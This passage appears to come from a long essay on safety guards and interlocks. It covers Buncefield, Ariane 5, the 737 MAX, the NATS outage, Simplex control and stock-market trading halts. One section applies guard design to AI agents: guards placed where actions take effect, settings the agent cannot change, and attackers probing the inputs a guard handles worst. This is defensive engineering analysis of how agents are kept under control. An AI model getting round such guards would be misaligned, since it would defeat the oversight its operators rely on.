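This contradicts the formulas' assumption that each test returns the guard to perfect condition. At Buncefield, a test could disable the guard if staff left the lever down afterwards, so more frequent testing would have created more chances for that mistake. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal, which is a better remedy than reminding staff about padlocks.

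The gauge stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December, or about 50 times a year. In the layer calculation, a fault that occurs 50 times a year instead of once in ten years makes an overflow 500 times as likely. Disabling the switch also removes the hundredfold reduction in likelihood that a working one would provide. The real increase was smaller because staff had noticed and freed the gauge on earlier occasions, but the safety margin that such calculations rely on was gone.

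Physically, the two devices failed independently, since a stuck gauge does not make a lever fall. But the same people were responsible for both, and having each device made the other's condition seem less urgent to them. Motherwell also maintained the gauge, and neither the company nor the site's management found out why it kept sticking. Supervisors often left the fault out of the log. In 2004 the site had kept Tank 912 in use for about three months with a switch that staff knew was broken. The regulators concluded that management "failed to scrutinise the combined unreliability" of the two systems.

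Investigators recommended that depots of this kind install automatic overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. The advice is sound, but the switch at Buncefield was already a separate device, and separate wiring would not have ensured that the padlock was fitted. UKOPA notes that a later report also called for better maintenance management.

A plausibility monitor could have caught the stuck gauge. The level on the screen did not change between 03:05 and 05:37. The pipeline's recorded flow rate was 550 cubic metres an hour before a late increase to 900. If it supplied at least 550 throughout, it delivered at least about 1.4 million litres in that time. Newer versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data, but the depot had not upgraded, and its supervisors could not see that pipeline's flow rate.

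### The accidents that did not happen

Investigators seldom write reports about guards that work. If a guard stops 990 of 1,000 dangerous events and the other ten become accidents, the guard will have failed in every case that anyone investigates. Although accident reports are good evidence of how guards fail, they are therefore poor evidence of the failure rate.

Successful trips are also easy to mislabel as spurious. The blown fuses looked like a nuisance until the physicist in Chicago investigated, and someone might have argued for removing the circuits that caused them. A fair count has to record the cause of each trip, including those that seem pointless.

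American railroads are an exception. Their positive train control systems brake a train automatically, for instance when it is going too fast. Railroads must report failures of these systems and the number of times a system intervened and can reasonably be assumed to have prevented an accident, according to FRA's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024), a notice from the US railroad regulator. These two figures are much more informative than accident reports alone. The number of prevented accidents is still an estimate by the companies that run the trains, and in some cases the driver might have braked a second later anyway.

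Most industrial guards face real demands too rarely for engineers to measure their reliability by counting them. After 3,000 demands without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that a system fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. A safety system with less than one demand a year would need over 3,000 years to show this, so engineers rely on test results from many similar devices. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with 2 hidden failures per million hours fails a yearly test about once in 56 years. A plant with 25 of these components would find a failure roughly every two years, which is often enough to notice if the true rate is much higher than the manufacturer's figure.

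The cost of spurious trips is even harder to state in general. Depending on the plant, a company might grade each trip on a scale from under €100,000 to €50 million. Production losses are the easy part to count, but production records don't show when operators learn to dismiss a machine's stops, as the operator in Tyler had.

### What carries over to software agents

Separating the guard from the system it checks is the industrial practice that carries over most directly to AI agents. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Llama Guard, a language model that classifies harmful text, does not decide which tool calls an agent may make, and that NeMo Guardrails, which steers conversations, does not isolate the programs an agent runs. An agent's guard should sit where the action takes effect, like the shutdown valve on a pipe, and the agent should not be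 able to change the guard's settings. At Buncefield, everyone in the control room could alter the alarm levels, although this played no known part in the accident.

Redundancy carries over less well. Two copies of a program will make the same mistake on the same input, so for programming errors β is 100% and the second copy helps only with other failures, such as a server crash. Leveson and Turner therefore want designers to treat software as a single component and to make sure that one software error cannot cause a catastrophe. For the kettle shop, a cap at the bank on total daily refunds would be a better second guard than another copy of the purchase price rule, because it uses different code and different data.

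A shop's guard is much easier to test than a plant's interlock. Every morning, the shop can submit a $5,000 refund from a test account and check that the guard blocks it. If the guard developed hidden faults at the same rate as the tank sensor, daily tests would cut its probability of failure on demand from 0.01 to about 0.00003. But such a test finds only the faults it exercises, such as a rule that somebody switched off during an update. AECL's quality manager claimed that the Therac-25 software had been tested for 2,700 hours, and later explained that he meant hours of use. Those hours did not reveal the fault that occurred when an experienced typist corrected an entry within eight seconds.

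An agent's guard may also be called on more often in a week than a tank's guard is in a century, so its owner can count how many errors it stops and how many it misses. But the count describes the past mix of errors, which a new version of the model can change overnight. And unlike an accidental overfill, an attacker will look for the inputs that the guard handles worst.

The physics of a tank is also stable. The level can't rise faster than the pipe can fill the tank, so an engineer can calculate how quickly the valve must act. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* (2026) proposes a similar protective layer for agents that control physical equipment, with limits that a program enforces many times a second. It cites work in which such limits kept a system safe and still let it finish its tasks, provided the model of the system's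 motion was accurate enough. Guaranteeing safety while the system's dynamics change remains an open problem. An agent that sends emails or edits databases has no equation of motion, so its designers have to choose limits on other grounds.

The biggest loss with a software guard is a known failure rate. Manufacturers can measure how quickly a sensor wears out from thousands of others, but a programming error is present from the start and causes harm whenever the right circumstances arise. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, a review of the case thirty years on, argues that nobody can put a meaningful probability on a specific software flaw, and that anyone who knew enough about the flaw to do so could fix it instead. Putting λ = 0.02 into the formulas for a software guard would therefore give a precise but unfounded answer.

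Leveson would instead base the decision on evidence that somebody can verify. The US Navy's submarine safety program does this and excludes predicted probabilities. Before the program began in 1963, the navy lost a submarine about every three years, and by 2017 it had lost none that the program covered. The program also changed much else about how the navy builds and maintains submarines, so we can't tell from this record whether excluding probabilities made the difference. For a software guard, such evidence would include the results of the daily test, a record of who can change the limits, and a log of every action that got through despite exceeding a limit.

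## Wrong data, missing data and the cost of stopping

A daily test can show that the kettle shop's guard still blocks a $5,000 refund, but it doesn't show what the guard does when the order database is down and the purchase price is missing. The guard must still either let the refund through or stop it, and the right choice depends on how much harm stopping it would do.

### Failing open, failing closed and doing less

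When a guard can't check an action, it fails open if it lets the action through and fails closed if it blocks it. (Software circuit breakers reverse these terms, since an open breaker blocks calls.) The lock on a fire exit should fail open in a power cut, because people may need to get out, while the lock on a drug cabinet should fail closed. A third option is a reduced mode, in which the system keeps working but does less.

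The cost rule for alarms also helps decide whether a guard should allow or block actions when it lacks the data to check them. At the large retailer, ten actions in a million are faulty, each fault costs $4,000 and each wrong stop costs $5. Letting an average action through unchecked therefore costs 4 cents in expected losses and blocking it costs $5, so failing open is about 125 times cheaper.

This assumes that faults are no more common than usual while the guard cannot check actions, which is often untrue. Citigroup's missing price feed removed the amount from a warning and also hid the error from the trader, and an attacker may disable a guard on purpose. If a fault becomes more than 125 times as likely, above 1 in 800, the retailer should fail closed.

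A reduced mode avoids much of this guesswork. While the order records are down, the retailer could pay a limited number of refunds of up to $50 and hold larger ones. A fault then costs $50 instead of $4,000, and most customers still get their money on time.

### Ariane 5: the wrong response to a detected error

On 4 June 1996, the launch team in French Guiana held the countdown of the first Ariane 5 rocket for about an hour because of poor visibility. Stopping on the ground did little harm, but half a minute after lift-off, an automatic shutdown of two computers destroyed the rocket. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of an inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, describes the sequence of events.

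Two identical units measured the Ariane 5 rocket's orientation and movement, one active and the other on standby. Each ran a program that aligned its instruments before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, although it served no purpose after liftoff. The program converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4, which built up horizontal speed more slowly, so on Ariane 5 the number became too large to fit.

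Both units detected the error. Their specification required them to report any such error, save the details and shut down. The standby unit shut down first, and the active one followed in the next 72-millisecond cycle. The active unit then sent data that included a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions, and the rocket veered. The boosters separated from it, and the self-destruct system fired.

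Lions concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". The designers were planning for random hardware faults, where shutting down makes sense because a healthy standby takes over. But these two units ran the same software and received much the same data. Restarting them would not have helped, because a unit can't easily work out its orientation again in flight.

The alignment program kept running so that a countdown could resume after a short hold without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. This feature had helped once, on an Ariane 4 launch in 1989. It led to the in-flight shutdown on Ariane 5, which didn't need it.

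The engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That reasoning was correct for Ariane 4's trajectory, but nobody checked it against Ariane 5's. An absurdity bound depends on the same kind of reasoning, that no legitimate value will come near the limit.

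The board recommends that no sensor on the rocket should stop sending its best-effort data (Lions). This is right in flight, since an approximate orientation is far better than none. However, the data also need to be labelled as an estimate. The diagnostic pattern caused damage because the main computer treated it as a measurement.

### The 737 MAX: two sensors and no comparison

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls. Boeing added a function called MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling at high angles. MCAS used only one of the two sensors. When that sensor's reading crossed a threshold in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

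On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed after take-off from Jakarta. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people respectively (Albright, 2019). According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), the failure of a single angle sensor set off the problems on both flights.

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian investigator, gives the details of the first crash. Engineers had replaced the left sensor the day before, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high. The flight recorder stored readings from both sides, which already differed during the take-off roll. The cockpit should have shown a warning that the sensors disagreed, but a software error had tied this warning to an optional display that only about 20% of airlines, not including Lion Air, had chosen.

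MCAS could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but using the switch also reset MCAS, which acted again five seconds later if the reading was still high. The captain kept countering the movements, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The movements added up until the aircraft was descending even though the first officer was pulling on the control column with 103 pounds of force.

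A check that compared the two sensors, with any limit below 20 degrees, would have caught the fault. It could not have identified which sensor was wrong, but that wasn't necessary because the aircraft flies well without MCAS. The previous night's crew had the same fault, switched off the electric trim that MCAS used, and flew on to Jakarta. Unlike in the Ariane case, stopping the function was safe and had little downside.

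Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as "major" rather than "hazardous", and a "major" rating did not require a second sensor. It assumed that pilots would respond within about three seconds and fully correct the movement. Its simulator tests covered a movement of 0.6 degrees at high speed, but not repeated activations or the full 2.5 degrees at low speed.

KNKT also argues that the sensor was not reliable enough. It counts one failure in about a million sensor-hours on the 737 MAX, when the limit for a hazardous failure is one in 10 million. A rate based on one failure is very uncertain, and older 737s had a better record, with 25 false or unexplained stall warnings around take-off in more than 240 million flight hours. But even at one failure in 10 million hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 2,000 hours a year would have one about every five years, so comparing the sensors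 is a better safeguard than relying on failures being rare.

Albright worries that blaming the aircraft's design will obscure the need for better pilot training. The previous crew's success supports this concern, although they needed more than three minutes to recognize the problem and had a third pilot in the cockpit. Better training would have improved the pilots' chances, but comparing the sensors would have prevented the emergency caused by MCAS.

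Boeing's revised software compares the angle-of-attack sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*. MCAS can act only once each time the angle rises, and it has to stop while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. A separate monitor compares the stabilizer commands from the two flight computers and shuts off erroneous ones, so safety no longer depends on how quickly a pilot reacts.

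### Four checks on a reading

The simplest check on a pair of sensors is

|a − b| ≤ d

where a and b are the readings and d is the largest difference one expects between working sensors. If a system can't do without the measurement, it needs a third sensor to show which reading is wrong. The usual method is to take the middle value. With readings of 5, 6 and 26 degrees, the middle value is 6, while the average is a misleading 12.3. This works as long as only one sensor is wrong.

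Sensors can also agree and both be wrong, so it helps to compare a reading with a different kind of measurement. In calm air with the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly

angle of the nose − angle of climb

If the nose points 5 degrees above the horizon and the aircraft climbs at 2 degrees, the air meets the wing at about 3 degrees. A sensor reading of 24 degrees is then almost certainly wrong. But the measurements used for this check have to be independent of the sensor. On the Lion Air aircraft, the faulty sensor also distorted the airspeed and altitude shown on the captain's side, so a climb angle calculated from that altitude would have been unreliable too.

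A reading can also be correct but old. If a value can rise by at most v per minute and the reading x is s minutes old, the true value may be as high as x + vs. The guard should therefore require

x + vs ≤ L

where L is the limit. Suppose an account has a daily cap of $1,000, its recorded spending was $800 five minutes ago, and programs can spend up to $50 a minute. The true total could already be $1,050, so the guard should get a newer figure before it allows another payment. Software agents that act on an old copy of a database need the same check. It doesn't catch a stuck sensor that keeps sending the same number with a new time on it, like the tank gauge at Buncefield.

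Finally, a guard needs a separate answer for "unknown". If a program replaces a missing number with 0 or −1, later calculations treat it as real. Many programming languages have a special value for this purpose, called NaN ("not a number"), but it has a trap of its own, because every test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than something comes out false. Take these two rules for a payment:

- stop it if the amount is more than $5,000;
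- allow it if the amount is $5,000 or less, and otherwise stop it.

The rules "block the payment if the amount is above the limit" and "allow the payment only if the amount is at or below the limit" treat every real amount the same way. If the amount is NaN (not a number), however, both comparisons are false, so the first rule lets the payment through and the second stops it. A programmer can therefore write a check that fails open without intending to. It is safer to test for a missing value first and specify what should happen.

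### One flight plan stops the system

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year, the UK's air traffic control company, NATS, could not process flight plans automatically for six hours. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) contains the findings of the independent panel that the regulator, the CAA, commissioned to investigate.

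At 08:32 the system received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. To extract the UK part of the route, the software looked for the points where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. For the exit it chose DVL, the code for Deauville in France. But in the airline's original plan, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code. The aircraft therefore seemed to leave UK airspace long before entering it.

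The software correctly treated this as impossible. But it took the whole system offline, instead of just setting the plan aside, so that no false data could reach a controller. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and went offline too. All this took less than 20 seconds.

Staff could still enter plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 on a busy day. Engineers tried to restart the system several times, but the faulty plan was still first in the queue and stopped it again. After four hours they contacted the manufacturer, which worked out within about half an hour how to isolate the plan. By then NATS had cut the number of flights, first to 360 an hour at 11:00 and then to 30 an hour at 13:00. Automatic processing resumed shortly before 14:30, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

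The CAA estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 waited more than three hours and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel put the airlines' costs at about £65 million and the total at £75–100 million. It could not check the passenger figures directly because the airlines refused to share their passenger lists.

There were no safety incidents, and NATS stresses in its report that the system acted as designed. NATS defends the design by arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan was corrupt or many, and that controllers need data on every flight. The panel disagreed and wanted a way to quarantine a suspect plan.

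The panel has the better argument. The system had processed more than 15 million plans without this fault, so a single failure was much more likely to come from an odd plan than from general corruption. Several failures in a row would make general corruption more likely, so the software could distinguish the two cases by counting failures. It could set aside the first few plans that fail and stop everything only after, say, five failures in ten minutes.

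Somebody would still have to enter the quarantined plan by hand, but the system delivers flight data to controllers' computers four hours before they need it. Entering one plan takes about seven minutes, since seven terminals together handle 60 an hour. The manufacturer also objected that later messages often amend earlier ones, so a missing plan could corrupt the changes that follow. Holding all messages about that flight would solve this.

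NATS estimated that replacing 80% of the automatic capacity by hand would take about 200 more people and cost £10.75 million a year. Over the system's five years of service, that is about £54 million, less than the cost of the single failure. But NATS also expected manual entry to cause more typing errors, which could endanger flights, and the panel accepted that hiring on this scale was not justified. Quarantining a bad plan would instead have kept the automatic system running for all the others.

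### The Simplex architecture

Manual entry kept UK airspace open, but it could replace less than a tenth of the automatic capacity. Engineers can do better if they design a fallback from the start. One example is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better. A simple controller, which engineers can test and verify thoroughly, takes over when the system nears the limit of safe operation. A third component, also simple, decides when to switch.

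The boundary encloses the states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe, so it lies before the point where harm begins. The switch to the simple controller has to happen before the system crosses this boundary, so the complex controller may stay in control only if nothing it could do before the next check would take the system across.

Take a warehouse cart that a complex program steers at up to 2 metres a second. The fallback is a brake that slows the cart by 1 metre a second every second. At speed v and braking rate a, the cart needs v²/2a to stop, which is 2 metres. If the guard measures the distance to the wall every half second (T), the cart can travel another vT, or 1 metre, before the next check. The guard must therefore brake when the distance is at most

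vT + v²/2a + e

where e is the largest error in the measured distance. With a perfect sensor this is 3 metres, and with one that may be off by half a metre it is 3.5. A guard that waited until the wall was 2 metres away could brake too late even though its reading was correct.

This formula links the choice of fallback to the quality of the data. When the data are worse or older, the cart must switch to the fallback earlier, so it brakes more often when nothing is wrong. If the sensor gives no reading, the cart should brake immediately, because stopping in a warehouse does little harm.

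The fallback also has to remain available whenever the guard might need it. The pilots on Lion Air flight 610 could have switched off the electric trim and turned the stabilizer by hand. But nothing forced the switch to manual trim, and MCAS's repeated stabilizer movements took the aircraft towards a state where they could no longer hold it level with the control column. Boeing's new limit on MCAS works like a Simplex boundary, because it stops the function while the pilots can still recover. The Ariane rocket's standby unit protected only against hardware faults. A simpler program without the alignment function would have been a real fallback, because it would not have made the same conversion.

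Simplex works best when engineers can calculate how a machine will move. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of their figures for speed, braking and sensor error. If an oily floor doubled the stopping distance, for example, the cart's 3 metres would be too short.

### When there is nowhere safe to stop

A parked aircraft is in a safe state, unlike one over the Atlantic. When NATS restricted traffic, it could delay only flights still on the ground in Europe and neighbouring regions. Aircraft already in the air and flights leaving from other parts of the world kept coming. Staff therefore used most of the manual capacity to update the plans of airborne flights. The four hours of stored data gave them time to reduce traffic, but the data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed and route. NATS estimates that after about two hours there would be too many changes to enter by hand.

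Stopping a payment partway can also be unsafe. A transfer takes money from one account and adds it to another, and if a guard stops the program between the two steps, the money is in neither account. Citigroup had a similar problem in 2018, when part of a share purchase went through without its matching sale.

Within one database, a programmer can group the two steps into a transaction, which the database either completes or cancels as a whole. This usually isn't possible between two banks, so the program has to record each step. After a stop, it can then try to finish the transfer or return the money. It may be unable to finish the transfer because the receiving account has closed, or to return the money because the recipient has already spent it.

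A guard should check an action before its first irreversible step, when refusing it still does little harm. For a transfer, the guard should check the amount, the recipient and the running total before any money leaves the account. If it trips later, it should block new transfers but let the program complete or reverse those already under way. Blocking every payment command would also stop the program from returning the money.

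## Trading halts and how markets react to them

A trading halt is an automatic pause in trading after a price has moved by a set amount. Exchanges use halts for single shares and for the whole market. A halt stops everyone in a market at once, including investors whose orders contain no mistake. Investors know where the limit is, so they can act before the price reaches it. Economists disagree about whether this makes falls worse.

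### The rules for whole markets and single stocks

US exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of large companies lost more than 20% in a day. Regulators wanted to give investors time to gather information instead of trading in a panic, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school. The current version dates from 2013 and compares the S&P 500 index with its previous close. South Korea has a similar rule for its main index, the KOSPI (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026), and China briefly tried a much tighter one.

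| Market | First halt | Second halt | Close for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (S&P 500) | 7% fall, 15 minutes | 13% fall, 15 minutes | 20% fall |
| South Korea (KOSPI) | 8% fall, 20 minutes | 15% fall, 20 minutes | 20% fall |
| China, January 2016 (CSI 300) | 5% fall, 15 minutes | None | 7% fall |

If the S&P 500 closed at 5,000 the day before, the US limits are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.

For single stocks, US exchanges use a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. It sets a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes and prohibits trades outside it. The width of the band depends on the stock. With a 5% band and an average price of $100, a mistaken order to sell at any price can't trade below $95. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

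Limit Up-Limit Down sets its band around an average price that moves with the market, so a stock that falls by 1% every ten minutes stays inside the band and still loses almost a third of its value in a day. The rule therefore limits how fast a price can change, while the market-wide halt is closer to a limit on the total fall in a day.

South Korea also has a rule called the sidecar for program trading, in which computers send orders for many stocks at once. When KOSPI 200 index futures have moved by 5% and stayed there for a minute, the exchange suspends program orders in that direction for five minutes, while other investors can keep trading. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that the US scrapped its own sidecars in 1999 after the SEC found that halts could undermine price discovery, the process by which trading turns news into prices.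 The US now relies on market-wide halts and Limit Up-Limit Down. Hong Kong has a milder rule. When a major stock moves too far from its price five minutes earlier, trading continues, but only within a set price band for five minutes.

The Korean exchange had triggered the KOSPI sidecar 43 times in 2026 by 30 July, or about once every three trading days, compared with 26 times in all of 2008. By late September the count had reached 49 (Im, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, 2026). The exchange triggered the sidecar again on 23 November, for the second session in a row (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026).

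Full halts have also become common. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) counts the 6 November halt as the tenth of the year. *韩国股市暴跌 年内第十次触发熔断机制* (陈 and 孙, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, gives a higher count, having already reached ten on 15 October.

### How the fear of a halt can cause one

Suppose the S&P 500 is down 6.5% and an investor has borrowed money to buy shares. If the fall reaches 7%, trading halts and the investor can't sell for at least 15 minutes, whatever the news. Selling now avoids that risk, but if many investors sell, they push the fall to 7% and cause the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. It breaks the sixth condition for a useful limit, which is that people do not adapt to it.

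*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this behavior. The basic version, described below, comes from an earlier draft of the same title (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017).

1. The market has one stock, which pays a single amount at the end of the day. News arrives continuously and changes how large that amount is likely to be.

2. Two groups of investors disagree about how fast the amount will grow. One group expects the correct rate, μ. The other expects μ + δ, where δ rises after good news and falls after bad news. Whichever group is more optimistic borrows from the other to buy more of the stock.

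3. Without a halt, the price is an average of what the two groups think the stock is worth, weighted by their wealth.

4. With a halt, the market closes for the rest of the day once the price falls to (1 − α)S₀. Here S₀ is the opening price and α is the largest fall that the rule allows, such as 0.07.

5. Once the market has closed, optimists with debts can't sell if more bad news arrives, and could lose everything. They therefore refuse to hold any stock with borrowed money through the closure. For somebody to hold all the stock, its price has to fall to what the pessimists think it is worth.

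6. The optimists see this coming and start to sell before the price reaches the limit. Their sales lower the price and make it more volatile, so it is more likely to reach the limit.

Suppose the optimists value the stock at $100, the pessimists value it at $90, and the optimists own 80% of the wealth. Without a halt, the stock would trade at about $98. With a limit at $90, the market closes, because only the pessimists' valuation counts at that moment. If the optimists owned 95% of the wealth, the price without a halt would be about $99.50, which is further from the $90 limit. The distortion is greatest when the pessimists own little, a result that Chen and colleagues call surprising.

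In this model, the limit also has the benefit of making extremely large price ranges within a day less likely, but it makes medium-sized ranges more likely and raises volatility overall. The magnet effect is negligible when the price is far from the limit and generally grows as the price approaches it.

An exchange that sets its halt limit from past prices may choose one that is too tight. If the records come from years without a halt rule, they show how often the price used to fall by 5%, but not how often it will once investors fear a closure, so the exchange will underestimate the number of halts. A dose limit in an infusion pump doesn't have this problem, because a patient's need for a drug doesn't change when the dose gets near the limit.

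How much of this applies to real markets depends on the model's assumptions. In the basic model, a halt closes the market for the rest of the day, so a 15-minute halt should frighten investors less. The draft also assumes a market without panics or other imperfections, where a halt has few problems to fix and makes investors worse off by preventing them from sharing risk. The later version allows for irrational speculation. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a halt can then make investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to speculate or to share risk.

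### The test on S&P 500 futures

Real halts are too rare to test the model on them alone, so Chen and colleagues looked at how the market behaves as it approaches one. They used trades from 2013 to 2020 in E-mini S&P 500 futures, which closely follow the index, and measured how far the market was from the nearest limit at each moment. When the index is down 5%, for example, it is two percentage points from the 7% limit.

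As the market neared the limit, volatility rose at an increasing rate, sharp downward moves became more likely and trading volume grew (Vereckey), all of which the model predicts.

However, some of this volatility would occur without any halt, because the market gets close to the limit only on days with very bad news, which itself makes prices volatile. The faster rise near the limit is better evidence of the halt's effect, although the days that come closest are also likely to have the worst news.

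The US rule allows a cleaner comparison between selling caused by fear of a halt and selling caused by bad news. The 7% and 13% limits stop applying at 3:25 in the afternoon, as the 2017 draft by Chen and colleagues notes, and after that only a 20% fall stops trading. If the index is down 6.5% at 3:20 and investors are selling because they fear a halt, the selling should ease five minutes later. There would be no reason for selling caused by bad news to ease at that moment. However, the index is seldom so close to the limit at that time of day, so this comparison can seldom be made.

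### China's four days with a 5% limit

China introduced its market-wide halt in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, the CSI 300 index fell by 5% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. When trading resumed, the index reached the 7% limit in seven minutes, which closed the market for the day. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the session lasted 30 minutes, including the halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

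The speed of the second fall is consistent with the magnet effect. Once the index had passed the first limit, investors knew that a further drop of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day. But they also had bad economic news and a falling currency to worry about, and the index might have lost 7% even without any rule.

Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, studied both days by comparing Chinese A-shares, which trade in yuan, with B-shares, which trade in foreign currency. They conclude that the halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed price discovery. These criticisms are separate from the magnet effect. Delaying a fall that the news would have caused anyway is a nuisance, but a halt that frightens people into selling makes the fall larger. It is hard to tell from only two days of data how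 much of each happened.

The first US halt, on 27 October 1997, went much the same way. The limits were then set in points on the Dow Jones index, and a drop of 350 points, or 4.5%, stopped trading for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of the restart, the day's fall had reached the next limit of 550 points, about 7%, and the market closed early. It stabilized the next day. The US later switched to percentage limits and made them much wider.

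In both countries the first limit was at about 5% and the second at about 7%. Once the market reached the first limit, a further fall of about two percentage points, which is ordinary on a bad day, was enough to close it. This is a good reason not to place two limits close together, whether or not the magnet effect is real.

### The four US halts of March 2020

At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the S&P 500 reached the 7% limit on four days within ten days. It never reached 13%.

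The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, studied these halts using detailed records of trades and quotes. Its press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, reports that returns stabilized, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. Just before the halts, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading, which is the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts.

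The finding about the minutes before the halts is useful evidence that people did not rush to sell before the market closed, because such a rush should have produced a different pattern. The improvement after the halts is weaker evidence that they helped, because halts begin when prices are falling unusually fast, and such moments usually give way to calmer ones even without a halt.

The researchers also compared stocks at the bottom of the S&P 500 with similar stocks just outside it, and found no significant difference. This suggests that index membership didn't change the effect of a halt. The comparison can't show what the halt achieved, because trading stopped in both groups. Not all of the federation's results favor halts, even though it represents the businesses that run them. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell became more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than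 after a halt in a single stock.

Hui Chen also looked at the data from March 2020 and found no obvious signs that the market was working badly as the index approached the limit. Trading was fairly orderly in both studies, at least in some respects. The federation takes the later improvement as evidence that the halts helped, while Chen suspects that the market would have been fine without them. The orderly trading doesn't establish either conclusion, since knowing that a halt was coming might have kept people calm.

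### When pauses spread between securities

On 24 August 2015, US share prices dropped sharply at the opening. The market-wide halt did not trigger, but trading in individual securities was paused 1,278 times. Of these pauses, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange.

The price of such a fund normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy the fund and sell the shares when the fund is too cheap, and do the reverse when it is too expensive. To do this they need current prices for the shares. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* explains that safeguards against a crash kept nearly half of the funds' securities from trading on the New York Stock Exchange when the market opened. Without those prices, traders found it much harder to judge what the funds were worth. The funds' prices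 fell quickly, and this set off the pauses.

A guard on one security can therefore remove the reference that another guard depends on. But the missing prices don't fully explain the extreme price swings, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also had them even though all Nasdaq-listed stocks opened on time.

The pauses were concentrated in 327 exchange-traded products, which averaged more than three each, while about 80% of such products had none. Economists at the SEC looked for a pattern among 1,569 funds, 302 of which had paused. A fund's size, usual trading volume, volatility and liquidity (how easily investors can trade it without moving the price) did not appear to predict whether it would pause. A calculation using four variables (volume spikes, drops in liquidity, turnover and the fund's link with the S&P 500) correctly identified which of 20 very similar funds had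 paused, but 20 funds is a small sample for that many variables.

If large, busy funds are no safer than small ones, the usual reasons for giving them tighter bands are weaker, and so is the case for setting a separate limit for each fund. Investors also had trouble selling a fund that paused repeatedly, even though nothing was necessarily wrong with the shares it held. Katten, a law firm, says the SEC staff's review of that morning covers the lack of a uniform approach among exchanges.

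### What would have happened without the halt

Measuring the benefit of a halt would require comparing the market with the same market on the same day without the halt. Researchers can make this comparison only in a simulated market, such as one in which AI agents trade, and the result depends on how realistic the simulated traders are. In real markets, researchers have to compare the minutes before and after a halt, or days that came close to the limit with days that did not.

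Researchers also have few halts to study. US markets stopped on only five days from 1988 to March 2020. South Korea had about twice as many halts in 2026, so it should be a much better place to look for the magnet effect.

Outcomes there have been mixed so far. On 28 July the KOSPI opened 5.26% lower, triggered the sidecar and then reached the 8% limit. It closed down 10.84%, according to Prokerala's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026). On 15 October trading stopped with the index again 8% down, at 5,528, but it recovered slightly to close at 5,554 (EconoTimes' *KOSPI Ends Oct. 15 at 5,554.22 After Intraday Trading Halt* (2026)). Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that on 6 November the halt came three minutes after the opening, and that the exchange also used the sidecar shortly after trading resumed.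 Later news may have moved the index on each of these days, so the closing figures don't establish whether the halts succeeded or failed.

Critics worry that orders pile up during a sidecar and flood in when it ends, and that investors rush to trade before it begins, Lee reports. The economist Shin Se-don instead sees the fall in Korean shares as an inevitable correction after the market overheated. If Shin is right, the halts could not have prevented the losses, so it is unfair to judge them by whether the index kept falling.

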